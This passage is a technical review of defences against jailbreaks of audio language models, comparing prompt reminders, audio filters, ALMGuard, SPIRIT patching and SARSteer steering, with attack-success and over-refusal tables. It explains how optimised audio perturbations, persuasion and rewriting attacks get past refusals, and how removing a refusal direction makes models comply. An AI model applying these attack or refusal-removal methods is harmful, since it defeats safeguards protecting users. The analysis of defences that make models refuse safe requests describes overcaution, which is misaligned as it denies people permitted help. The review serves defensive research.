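Changing the input takes fewer resources than any other way of defending an audio language model. An operator can add safety instructions to the text prompt or process the recording before it reaches the model, and neither method requires a second model to screen requests. Prompt defences are meant to make the model use the refusals it has already learned. Simple audio processing is meant to disrupt the attack so that the model responds as it would to the plain request. ALMGuard, the most elaborate defence of this kind, adds a sound pattern to the audio that makes refusal more likely, so it has the same aim as the prompt defences.

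### Reminders and examples in the prompt

Self-Reminder, which researchers designed in 2023 for ChatGPT, places safety instructions before and after the user's request, each telling the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, uses this form as a baseline. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to audio models, also as a baseline. The reminder changes the text vectors $T$ but not the audio vectors $A$. Since the model predicts its answer from both, the reminder should make an opening such as "I'm sorry" more likely, and an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

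In-Context Defense uses examples instead of instructions. Jin and colleagues precede the spoken request with two written harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so two refusals make a third more likely. Attackers can exploit the same tendency with examples of compliance, as in one of the attacks Jin and colleagues tested.

AdaShield and FSD come from research on models that take images. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of audio jailbreaks, adapted both by replacing words such as "image" with "audio". It placed them after the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Five of the models it tested, including LLaMA-Omni and Gemini 2.0, didn't allow this, so for those it put them in the user's prompt instead.

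AdaShield's fixed version tells the model to examine the audio and the typed instruction together, to apologise if the content is harmful, and otherwise to carry out the instruction. Another version builds a pool of prompts by querying the target model and picks the best one for each input. FSD tells the model to check whether the audio contains speech and to withhold help if that speech is harmful. It adapts a prompt for images, where checking for text made more sense because written words in a picture can themselves be a warning sign. People normally make requests to an audio model by speaking, so the adapted prompt may make the model suspicious of nearly everything.

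### Noise, smoothing and downsampling

In 2024, when there was little research on jailbreaking audio language models, Peri and colleagues borrowed their noise defence from older work on speech recognition. They added random noise $n$ to the incoming waveform $x$ and set its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$x' = x + n, \qquad \text{ratio in decibels} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

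An optimised perturbation depends on precise values across thousands of samples. Speech is much more redundant, and the encoder can cope with some noise, so random noise should disrupt the perturbation well before it obscures the words. Randomised smoothing, a more rigorous version of this idea, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results, which can give a mathematical guarantee. Peri and colleagues used a single noisy copy, which takes much less computation but gives no such guarantee.

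The quietest noise tested, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 decibels, had a millionth of the speech's energy. That was roughly two to six times the energy of the average attack perturbation, and it stopped most attacks. At 30 decibels, where the noise had a thousandth of the speech's energy, the attack success rate was at most 2.2 percent.

The noise also made the models less useful. Peri and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions and counted the helpful answers. At 30 decibels, the count fell from 79 to 71 for one model built on Mistral, from 81 to 69 for another, and from 42 to 30 for a weaker model built on Flan-T5. At 60 decibels, the counts fell by 7 to 9. Peri and colleagues call the effect minimal, but an operator might disagree.

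Adding noise can also cause harmful responses. On SpeechGPT, random noise alone turned 20 to 22 percent of originally safe responses into harmful ones when each recording got three tries. Adding noise to every request could therefore make a model like SpeechGPT less safe for ordinary harmful questions, even while it stops optimised attacks.

Jin and colleagues tested noise alongside two other standard treatments. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible value. If the speech has a typical level of 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels, which is noisier than any setting Peri and colleagues tried.

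Local smoothing replaces each sample with the average of its neighbours, which weakens rapid changes. With a two-sample window, a tone at 1,000 hertz keeps 98 percent of its amplitude, while one at 7,000 hertz keeps about 20 percent. Most of the energy in speech lies at low frequencies, so the words remain intelligible. Downsampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples per second to 14,000 and then restores the original rate. This removes everything above 7,000 hertz and slightly alters the rest.

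These changes are mild, but downsampling cut the success rate of AdvWave, a signal attack optimised on the target model, from 86.4 to 10.6 percent on Qwen2-Audio. The attack must have been finely tuned to the exact waveform. On LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave still succeeded 54.2 percent of the time after downsampling, so an operator can't assume that a filter that works on one model will work on another.

### How ALMGuard computes its perturbation

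If an attacker can compute a perturbation that pushes a model towards a harmful answer, a defender should be able to compute one that pushes it towards a refusal. Jin and colleagues suppose that safety-trained models have "safety shortcuts", meaning that certain input patterns trigger a refusal. ALMGuard searches for one such pattern and adds it to every request, harmful or not.

The search starts with 50 spoken requests from AdvBench. Jin and colleagues alter each one with three attacks and choose a single target answer for all of them: "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." Let $s$ be the Mel-spectrogram that enters the model and $y^{\text{safe}}$ the target answer, which has $N$ tokens. The safety loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce that answer:

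$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(y^{\text{safe}}_j \mid y^{\text{safe}}_{<j},\, s\big)$$

A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, while one with probability 0.9 adds 0.1. Lowering the loss therefore makes the refusal more probable.

A perturbation that covers the whole spectrogram makes ordinary speech harder for the model to recognise. In Jin and colleagues' test on Qwen2-Audio, it raised the word error rate from 6.85 to 26.85 percent. Adding a penalty for recognition errors to the search lowered the rate only to 24.73 percent. They then restricted the perturbation to frequency bands where it would help safety a lot and hurt recognition little.

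To find those bands, they compute two gradients for each Mel band $f$ and average their sizes over the $T$ time steps. One gradient shows how strongly a small change in the band affects the safety loss. The other shows its effect on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$, the loss of a speech recogniser transcribing the same audio:

$$g^{s}_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}}{\partial s_{f,t}}\right|, \qquad g^{a}_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\partial s_{f,t}}\right|$$

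The score of a band is the ratio of the two, with a tiny constant $c$ to avoid division by zero:

$$r_f = \frac{g^{s}_f}{g^{a}_f + c}$$

Suppose one band has a safety gradient of 0.9 and a recognition gradient of 0.9, while another has 0.6 and 0.2. The first band affects refusals more, but its score is 1, while the second band's is 3. ALMGuard ranks the second band higher because changing it harms recognition less. The mask $m$ is 1 for the 48 bands with the highest scores and 0 for the other 80. Jin and colleagues average the gradients over the training examples, so every request gets the same mask.

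With the mask fixed, they look for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises the average safety loss over the attacks $a$ and requests $x$. Here $\phi$ turns a waveform into its Mel-spectrogram, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and no entry may exceed the limit $\epsilon = 0.5$ in size:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a,x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\big(\phi(a(x)) + m \odot \delta\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m \odot \delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

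Projected gradient descent solves this approximately. Each update takes a step of size $\eta$ that lowers the loss, clips every entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ (written $\Pi_\epsilon$), and resets the entries outside the mask to zero:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\big) \odot m$$

For example, if a step would move an entry from 0.49 to 0.52, the entry stops at 0.50. Attackers use the same algorithm to compute signal attacks, with a harmful answer as the target.

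The finished perturbation covers 30 seconds, the standard length of Whisper's input. At run time, ALMGuard only has to add it to each spectrogram, which should take almost no time. But a developer needs the model's gradients to compute the perturbation and control over the encoder's input to add it, so ALMGuard can't protect a model they can access only through an API.

The mask clearly limits the damage to speech. On Qwen2-Audio, it lowered the word error rate from 26.85 to 8.70 percent and left AdvWave's success rate at 3.1 percent. But it raised the success rate of PAIR-Audio, a semantic attack that automatically rewrites the request, from 27.5 to 34.9 percent. A narrower mask of 16 bands limited AdvWave-P, a variant of AdvWave, to 12.5 percent success, about the same as a 48-band mask. The extra bands therefore seem to matter mainly for semantic attacks. It is less clear that signal attacks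 depend on the selected bands, and an exploratory audit in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) was inconclusive.

### Results against six attacks

Jin and colleagues tested ALMGuard and five simpler defences against six attacks on Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. Three are signal attacks: AdvWave, AdvWave-P, and a method by Gupta and colleagues that uses one optimised sound for many requests. The other three are semantic attacks: automatic rewriting, written examples of compliance, and spoken persuasion. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four models, in percent.

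| Defence | AdvWave | AdvWave-P | Gupta and colleagues | Rewriting | Examples of compliance | Persuasion | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 68.5 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 18.3 | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Noise | 15.0 | 22.4 | 15.4 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 42.9 | 25.4 |
| Smoothing | 18.4 | 36.9 | 20.5 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 42.8 | 28.4 |
| Downsampling | 21.5 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 35.9 | 17.5 | 42.6 | 28.3 |
| Self-Reminder | 20.6 | 36.8 | 20.9 | 28.3 | 9.0 | 35.9 | 25.3 |
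| In-Context Defense | 22.3 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 24.7 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 21.6 |
| ALMGuard | 4.6 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 36.0 | 14.6 |

ALMGuard has the lowest overall average attack success rate, but almost all of its lead comes from the signal attacks. It cut their average from 50.4 to 4.8 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for In-Context Defense. Against the semantic attacks, it cut the average only from 32.9 to 24.4 percent. Self-Reminder did equally well there, and In-Context Defense did better, at 19.8 percent. In their summary, Jin and colleagues highlight a reduction to 4.6 percent for "advanced" audio attacks, which matches only the AdvWave column.

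ALMGuard is weakest against persuasion. Jin and colleagues tested 145 persuasive prompts, and on Qwen2-Audio the defence lowered the success rate from 47.6 to 46.2 percent, a difference of two prompts. They ran each test once, so a change that small could easily be chance. On Qwen2.5-Omni, ALMGuard lowered the rate from 77.9 to 70.3 percent. Noise, smoothing and downsampling all made that model more vulnerable to persuasion than it was without a defence. Filters like these would not be expected to stop persuasion, since the argument is still intelligible in a slightly noisy recording.

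The signal results extend beyond the attacks in the training set. Jin and colleagues trained the perturbation on AdvWave, AdvWave-P and rewriting, but not on the method by Gupta and colleagues, whose success rate fell from 29.3 to 1.9 percent. The test requests seem to overlap with the training requests, however, because the AdvWave rates fit a test on all 520 AdvBench recordings, which would include the 50 from training. Jin and colleagues also prove a bound on performance against unseen attacks, but the bound assumes that these attacks come from the same distribution as the training examples.

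The best choice also depends on the model, which averages over four models hide. On LLaMA-Omni, ALMGuard had an overall attack success rate of 8.1 percent, against 18.2 for In-Context Defense. On Lyra-Base, In-Context Defense did better overall, at 9.1 percent against 13.5, but only because of one attack, which uses written examples of compliance. This attack succeeded 42.7 percent of the time on undefended Lyra-Base, 40.2 percent with ALMGuard, and 0.2 percent with In-Context Defense, which counters it with written examples of refusal. Over the other five attacks, ALMGuard was slightly ahead, at 8.1 percent against 10.9. In-Context Defense made Lyra-Base more vulnerable to rewriting and persuasion.

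Plain noise did almost as well as ALMGuard against AdvWave on Qwen2-Audio. It cut the attack's success rate to 3.7 percent, compared with 3.1 for ALMGuard, a difference of about three requests in 520. ALMGuard did much better than noise against the method by Gupta and colleagues on the same model (0.5 percent versus 18.1) and against AdvWave on LLaMA-Omni (2.9 percent versus 54.8). On Lyra-Base, however, noise cut AdvWave's success rate to 0.2 percent, while ALMGuard cut it only to 10.6.

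All of these tests are static, and most of ALMGuard's advantage on LLaMA-Omni disappeared when the attacker optimised AdvWave against the defended model.

### The cost to speech understanding

To measure how much performance ordinary users lose, Jin and colleagues computed word error rates on 500 clips from LibriSpeech, a standard set of read English speech. They also had a language model score, from 1 to 10, the answers to 800 spoken questions from AirBench, a general test of audio models.

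| Defence | Word error rate, Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, Lyra-Base | Answer score, Qwen2-Audio | Answer score, LLaMA-Omni | Answer score, Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.85% | 9.03% | 6.25 | 4.95 | 7.26 |
| Noise | 12.14% | 10.99% | 5.65 | 4.67 | 7.27 |
| Smoothing | 8.72% | 9.23% | 5.55 | 4.87 | 7.23 |
| Downsampling | 7.85% | 9.10% | 5.85 | 4.93 | 7.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 33.12% | 9.23% | 5.64 | 4.50 | 7.49 |
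| In-Context Defense | 15.83% | 9.18% | 6.16 | 3.41 | 7.71 |
| ALMGuard | 8.70% | 7.87% | 5.69 | 4.68 | 6.02 |

On Qwen2-Audio, noise nearly doubled the word error rate, while ALMGuard raised it by less than two points. This is the best argument for ALMGuard over noise on that model, but the advantage doesn't appear in the answer scores, which are almost identical at 5.65 and 5.69. Both are well below the undefended score of 6.25, though Jin and colleagues call ALMGuard's loss negligible.

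Self-Reminder's word error rate of 33.12 percent on Qwen2-Audio is surprisingly high for a defence that doesn't alter the audio. Jin and colleagues suspect that the reminder made the model refuse to transcribe harmless recordings. If each refusal counted as a transcript with every word wrong, a refusal rate of about 28 percent would explain the whole increase without any decline in speech recognition. On Lyra-Base, the word error rate rose only to 9.23 percent.

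ALMGuard's results are least favourable on Qwen2.5-Omni, the newest of the four models. Jin and colleagues found that narrow masks didn't stop semantic attacks on it, so they dropped the mask and perturbed all 128 bands. The answer score fell from 7.26 to 6.02, and rewriting still succeeded 51.2 percent of the time, down from 60.4. In-Context Defense had nearly the same overall attack success rate (21.5 percent against ALMGuard's 20.7) and raised the answer score to 7.71. Jin and colleagues consider ALMGuard's trade-off acceptable, but on these numbers an operator of Qwen2.5-Omni would do better with In-Context Defense, which only adds two examples to the prompt.

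Both tests used only speech. The mask spares the bands that matter for transcription, which may not be the ones needed to recognise an instrument or an alarm. ALMGuard could therefore reduce performance more on questions about music or background sound.

### Refusals that a general benchmark misses

Neither of these tests measures how often a defence makes a model refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. To measure this, *SARSteer* uses a language model to rewrite each spoken harmful question as a harmless one with similar wording. For instance, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. The paper then tests AdaShield and FSD on Qwen2-Audio, using 250 of these pairs and AirBench.

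| Prompt | Refusals, harmful requests | Refusals, matched safe requests | Refusals, AirBench | AirBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 21.6% | 1.23% | 7.43 |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 2.78% | 7.39 |
| FSD | 90.0% | 63.6% | 2.64% | 7.31 |

Both prompts appear to have little effect on AirBench. Refusals stay below 3 percent, and AdaShield's score is within the range of 7.36 to 7.43 that the undefended model produced over five runs with different random seeds. On the matched pairs, however, FSD led the model to refuse 70 more harmful requests and 105 more safe ones, while AdaShield added 34 harmful refusals and 36 safe ones. Most AirBench questions are so far from anything harmful that even a crude prompt doesn't make the model refuse them, so an operator who tested only on AirBench would miss the added refusals of safe requests such as a question about bank statements.

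On the harmful half of the pairs, the FSD prompt cut Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate from 51.6 to 12.0 percent, and the AdaShield prompt cut it to 30.0 percent. On Kimi-Audio, AdaShield cut the rate from 15.6 percent to zero, but FSD raised it to 19.6 percent. AdaShield reached zero by making Kimi-Audio refuse almost indiscriminately. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and safe requests shrank from 22.8 percentage points to 5.2, and on a second set of pairs, built from AdvBench, it refused safe requests more often than harmful ones.

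Newer models also refuse safe requests under these defences. With AdaShield, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Mini each refused 54 to 55 percent of the safe requests, compared with at most 1 percent without it. With FSD, they refused 11 to 12 percent. Qwen3-Omni gained very little in return because it was already fairly safe. AdaShield lowered its attack success rate from 7.2 to 3.6 percent. *SARSteer* attributes the refusals to prompts that tell the model both to refuse and to comply, and leave it to work out which applies.

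Their refusal counts are approximate because they treat an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "avoid", "It's important to note" and "Hello!". A helpful answer with a word of caution could therefore count as a refusal. On Qwen2.5-Omni with AdaShield, the published rates imply that at least 17 percent of the answers to harmful requests counted as both refusals and successful attacks. The developers also had an interest in showing that defence prompts cause over-refusal, since their own method competes with such prompts. Still, the newer models without a defence almost never triggered the list on safe requests, so the list alone can't explain a jump to refusing more than half of them.

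The evidence for ALMGuard has the same gap, because Jin and colleagues also tested it on AirBench. *AEGIS* reports results for ALMGuard retrained on Qwen2-Audio and tested on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests designed to expose excessive caution. The undefended model refused 36.8 percent of them. ALMGuard and a defensive system prompt from another benchmark each raised that rate by 12 percentage points.

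Neither defence improved safety much in that comparison. With ALMGuard, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.55 to 13.09 percent on attacks from AJailBench, from 16.70 to 22.73 percent on attacks from *JALMBench*, and from 42.45 to 43.55 percent on dialogues from SACRED-Bench. From the same baselines, the defensive prompt lowered the share to 9.73 percent on AJailBench and 33.94 percent on SACRED-Bench but raised it to 26.96 percent on *JALMBench*. *AEGIS* trained ALMGuard on its own data, which may not suit it, and none of the three sets contains AdvWave, the attack ALMGuard handles best. The results are compatible with ALMGuard working against optimised signals but doing little against other attacks, which is also roughly what Jin and colleagues' own table shows.

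## Changing the model's internal activations: steering and patching

Activation defences change the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, whereas filters and defensive prompts change what the model receives. The two main examples for audio are SPIRIT and SARSteer. SPIRIT is designed to undo the effect of an optimised perturbation, so that the model processes the request as it would the original recording. SARSteer pushes the model towards refusal whether or not the recording contains a perturbation, and its tests mostly used plainly spoken harmful questions.

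### Patching from a cleaner recording

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) first tested a white-box signal attack on Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Three synthetic voices spoke 246 harmful requests from AdvBench. Neither model complied with any of the clean recordings or those containing random noise. Optimised perturbations succeeded 79.5 percent of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7 percent on LLaMA-Omni.

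These rates are probably a little high, because a program counted successes by searching answers for phrases such as "Sure" and "Here". In one published example of a successful attack, Qwen2-Audio answered a request for a book promoting drug use with a summary of *The Great Gatsby*.

SPIRIT rests on the idea that a perturbation does most of its damage through a small set of sensitive neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes at each position in the sequence. To find the sensitive ones, the researchers run the model on a clean recording and on its perturbed version. Let $c_n$ be a neuron's value at position $n$ in the clean run and $p_n$ its value in the perturbed run. The neuron's score is the average size of the change over all $L$ positions:

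$$\text{score} = \frac{|p_1 - c_1| + |p_2 - c_2| + \dots + |p_L - c_L|}{L}$$

Suppose a neuron's values at three positions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for the clean recording and 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3 for the perturbed one. The absolute changes are 0.7, 0.1 and 1.2, so the neuron's score is their average, 0.67. SPIRIT ranks the neurons by this score and selects the top 0.1 to 20 percent in either the encoder or the language model.

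Djanibekov and colleagues compared three ways of changing the selected neurons. Patching restores the clean values (0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in the example). Adding a bias of 1 gives 1.9, 1.4 and 2.3. Pruning sets all three values to zero. Patching requires clean values, but in practice an operator receives only the attacker's recording. The proposed solution is to run a noise-reduction program on that recording and patch from the result.

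### What the 99 percent figure measures

The table gives results on Qwen2-Audio, the only model the researchers tested the defences on. Attack success is 100 minus their published defence success rate. Where a cell has several values, they are in the same order as the shares or strengths listed.

| Change | Share of neurons | Attack success rate | Answer score on AirBench, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
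| None | – | 79.5% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser alone | – | 0.8% | 6.28 |
| White noise, three strengths | – | 2.4 / 1.4 / 4.1% | 5.96 / 5.47 / 5.25 |
| Encoder: patching | 5 / 10 / 20% | 0.68 / 0.14 / 0.14% | 6.49 / 6.41 / 6.33 |
| Encoder: bias | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 5.97 / 5.39 / 5.04 |
| Encoder: pruning | 1 / 2 / 3% | 0.41 / 0 / 0% | 6.49 / 6.16 / 5.68 |
| Language model: patching | 5 / 10 / 20% | 3.66 / 1.49 / 0.95% | 6.80 / 6.83 / 6.83 |
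| Language model: bias | 5 / 10 / 20% | 31.57 / 11.79 / 2.57% | 6.75 / 6.64 / 5.83 |
| Language model: pruning | 5 / 10 / 20% | 39.84 / 26.56 / 9.62% | 6.63 / 6.33 / 5.64 |

Djanibekov and colleagues claim robustness of up to 99 percent with negligible impact on utility. The closest match in their results is patching 20 percent of the language model's neurons, which stopped 99.05 percent of attacks with an answer score of 6.83. But the two numbers come from different systems. In the attack test, the researchers patched from the original clean recording so that the quality of the denoiser would not affect the result. In the utility test, they patched from denoised audio. A defender who had the clean recording could give it directly to the model, which would refuse, so the 99 percent figure is an optimistic estimate for a real system.

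The denoiser alone worked just as well as patching against the attack. The published rates are consistent with a test on 738 recordings (246 requests in three voices) in which six attacks still succeeded after denoising and seven after patching 20 percent of the language model. But patching damaged ordinary answers less, scoring 6.83 against 6.28 for the denoiser. Those scores come from a tenth of AirBench, or about 200 questions, so patching's small gain over the undefended model's 6.77 is probably chance.

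The defences made Qwen2-Audio less accurate at transcribing clear speech. Its word error rate was 2.64 percent without a defence, 2.86 percent with encoder patching, 3.40 percent with the denoiser alone, and between 3.15 and 3.66 percent with language-model patching. The researchers describe language-model patching as fully preserving the model's usefulness, but at two of its three settings it raised the error rate more than the denoiser did.

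A perfect defence rate can be misleading. Adding a bias to just 0.1 percent of the encoder's neurons stopped every attack, but it also raised the word error rate to 85.93 percent, and the phrase search counts the model's confused replies as safe. The AirBench answer score was still 5.97, almost the same as with mild white noise, where the word error rate was 7.25 percent. AirBench also covers music and other sounds, so its score evidently doesn't always reflect a near-total loss of speech recognition.

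The results give some support to the idea of sensitive neurons, since selecting neurons by their ranking stopped attacks with fewer changes than selecting them at random. In the language model, though, attacks still succeeded 39.84 percent of the time after pruning 5 percent of the neurons, compared with 3.66 percent after patching the same share. Silencing the disturbed neurons isn't enough there, because the model also depends on the information they carried.

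SPIRIT is slow for a training-free defence. Djanibekov and colleagues report that it needs three times the normal inference, plus the denoiser. They tested it with a static attack, which was optimised against the undefended model and not adapted to SPIRIT.

### Why steering vectors taken from speech failed

Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at a layer, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

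$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*SARSteer* first tried two recipes for $v$ from research on text models, using 100 spoken harmful questions and their matched safe versions. Each recipe averages activations at the last position of the input. One subtracts the average for harmful questions from the average for safe ones. The other uses only harmful questions and subtracts the average for those the model answered from the average for those it refused:

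$$v_{\text{safe}-\text{harmful}} = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_{\text{refused}-\text{answered}} = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

Both vectors raised the attack success rate on 250 other harmful questions. On Qwen2-Audio, the rate rose from 51.6 percent to 84.0 percent with the safe-minus-harmful vector and to 90.8 percent with the refused-minus-answered vector. On Kimi-Audio, it rose from 15.6 percent to 72.4 percent and 30.7 percent, respectively.

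To explain this, the developers plotted the activations of Qwen2-Audio with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Harmful and safe text questions overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, while harmful and safe spoken questions were separate at every layer. The developers concluded that harmful and safe speech share no region through which steering could move an activation from one group to the other, so a steering vector taken from speech acts as noise.

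Two clear clusters in a t-SNE plot are reasonable evidence that most harmful questions sit near other harmful questions, because the method tries to keep near neighbours together. But t-SNE doesn't preserve long distances, so the width of a gap means little, and the picture can change with the settings. A plot of unaltered activations also can't show what happens when someone alters them. Steering can work even if the two groups don't overlap, as long as shifting the activations in some direction changes the answer.

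As the developers themselves suggest, the early separation may also arise because speech has already passed through a 32-layer encoder when it reaches the language model, whereas text arrives almost unprocessed.

They supported the plots with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations are arranged internally, with 1 meaning identical. Harmful and safe questions scored 0.67 in text and 0.06 in speech. This difference is real, but the measure subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, so moving every harmful activation by the same amount would leave the score unchanged. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, so the score can't show whether that vector would work.

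A simpler explanation for the safe-minus-harmful vector is that it points the wrong way. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) follows earlier work on text models and defines the refusal direction as harmful minus benign. A model refuses when a request registers as harmful, so a shift in the opposite direction should make it comply. In *SARSteer*, the safe-minus-harmful vector did raise attack success on the 250 test questions for all five models trained to follow instructions. On Qwen3-Omni, the published rates imply that refusals of harmful questions fell from about 92 to 31 percent. Noise would be unlikely to have such a consistent effect. The exception was the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which lacks instruction training and whose attack success fell from 62.8 to 45.6 percent. It had refused harmful and safe questions at about the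 same rate before steering, so it may have had no clear refusal direction to reverse.

Foo and Lee also show that directions taken from speech can affect refusal. They measured the margin by which a model favours a first word that typically opens a refusal over one that opens a helpful answer. On Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the speech-derived direction at layer 16 lowered this margin from 6.85 to −0.25 and turned 75 percent of refusals into harmful answers. Adding the direction to benign requests raised the margin by 7.24, while random directions had little effect. Part of the speech-derived direction's effect is due to phrasing, since the benign prompts came from templates. With naturally worded benign prompts, removing the direction lowered the margin by only 1.79.

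In the same experiment, harmful and benign speech were almost perfectly separable at layer 8, but removing the direction there changed the margin by only 0.10. Clear separation in a plot therefore does not establish that a direction has a large effect. At layer 16, a direction that Foo and Lee fitted on text had 99 percent of the effect of the one fitted on speech.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, likewise found that the refusal vectors for speech and text on Qwen2.5-Omni were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.974. Their defence, OmniSteer, uses a shared vector and trains small adapters to adjust the steering strength. It raised the average refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9 to 91.2 percent, though that average also covers text, images and video.

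None of this explains why the refused-minus-answered vector, which points towards refusal, raised attack success on four of the five instruction-trained models. On the fifth, Voxtral-Mini, the vector cut attack success from 34.0 to 26.8 percent. Refused and answered questions may differ in topic, in which case the vector would partly capture the topic. These two recipes clearly failed on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, which neither of the later studies tested. But the evidence doesn't support the broader claim in *SARSteer* that speech activations are unsuitable for steering.

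### How SARSteer builds its vector

SARSteer gets its direction from text while leaving the audio unchanged. The developers run the model on each of the 100 spoken harmful questions twice, once with the ordinary typed instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." appended to it. At each layer, they subtract the average activation without the sentence from the average with it:

$$\hat{v} = \mu_{\text{harmful + refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

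The vector represents how the sentence changes the model's internal state. Adding it later serves a similar purpose to a defensive prompt, but the operator can choose how strongly to apply it.

Used on its own, $\hat{v}$ also pushes the model to refuse safe requests. SARSteer tries to reduce this by removing the part of $\hat{v}$ that lies along the main directions in which safe requests vary. Principal component analysis finds those directions from the activations of the 100 matched safe questions. It first picks the direction along which they vary most, then the next most varied direction at right angles to it, and so on. SARSteer keeps ten directions at each layer as the columns of a matrix $U$ and subtracts the part of $\hat{v}$ that lies along them:

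$$\hat{v}_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,\hat{v}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions and one safe direction, $u = (0.8,\ 0.6)$, and let $\hat{v} = (3,\ 1)$. The overlap is $3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3$, so the part to remove is $3u = (2.4,\ 1.8)$. This leaves $\hat{v}_\perp = (0.6,\ -0.8)$, which is at right angles to $u$.

SARSteer adds $\alpha\hat{v}_\perp$ at every layer for each token the model generates, with $\alpha = 0.1$. In the example, an activation of $(2,\ 5)$ becomes $(2.06,\ 4.92)$. Its coordinate along $u$ stays at 4.6, whereas adding the original vector would have moved it to 4.9.

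This protects the safe directions at the moment of the addition, but SARSteer adds the same vector to every request, harmful or safe. Any selectivity has to come from how the rest of the model responds. The developers approximate the tendency to refuse by $s(h) \approx w^\top h + b$, so steering changes it by

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, w^\top \hat{v}_\perp$$

If $w$ were the same for all requests, harmful and safe ones would move equally far towards refusal. The argument depends on the assumption that, for safe requests, $w$ lies almost entirely within the safe directions. Principal component analysis doesn't show this, because it finds the directions in which activations vary, not the changes that cause a refusal.

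The developers computed $\hat{v}_\perp^\top h$ for individual requests, and it averaged −552 for harmful questions and −651 for safe ones. The difference was statistically significant, but it describes activations before steering. How much steering changes refusal depends on $w$, which they didn't measure. The evidence that SARSteer is selective therefore comes from its test results.

A similar problem occurs with images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, steered vision models with refusal directions taken from text. Safe images triggered refusals too, in 96.4 percent of cases at one layer of Gemma 3. To correct this, they subtracted the average activation for randomly coloured images, which removes what all images have in common. They didn't test audio.

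### SARSteer's results on six models

The table shows results on the 250 pairs of spoken questions that *SARSteer* kept for testing. The gap is the refusal rate for harmful questions minus the rate for their safe versions, in percentage points, and can be calculated from the paper's "balanced refusal rate". A model that refuses everything or nothing has a gap of zero.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Gap, before → after | Safe questions refused, before → after |
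|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 → 10.8% | 40.4 → 59.9 | 21.6% → not reported |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 → 10.0% | 22.8 → 77.6 | not reported |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8 → 0.0% | 14.4 → 6.4 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 → 31.2% | 43.6 → 60.4 | 0.0 → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 → 5.2% | 90.6 → 88.0 | 1.0 → 1.6% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 → 30.0% | 42.8 → 38.4 | 0.4 → 0.8% |

SARSteer works best on Qwen2-Audio. It reduced attack success to 10.8 percent, about the same as the FSD prompt's 12.0, but the gap between refusal rates for harmful and safe questions was 59.9 points, compared with 26.4 for FSD. Over five runs with different random seeds, average attack success fell from 53.1 to 11.6 percent, so chance can't account for the improvement. SARSteer probably increases refusals of safe questions on this model, which were originally 21.6 percent. Given the 59.9-point gap, they increase if the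 model refuses more than 81.5 percent of harmful questions, which seems likely when so few attacks succeed.

Kimi-Audio's safety improved less, but the model became much better at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones. On MiDashengLM, attack success fell to zero but the gap shrank to 6.4 points, so the model was refusing, or failing to answer, harmful and harmless questions at almost the same rate.

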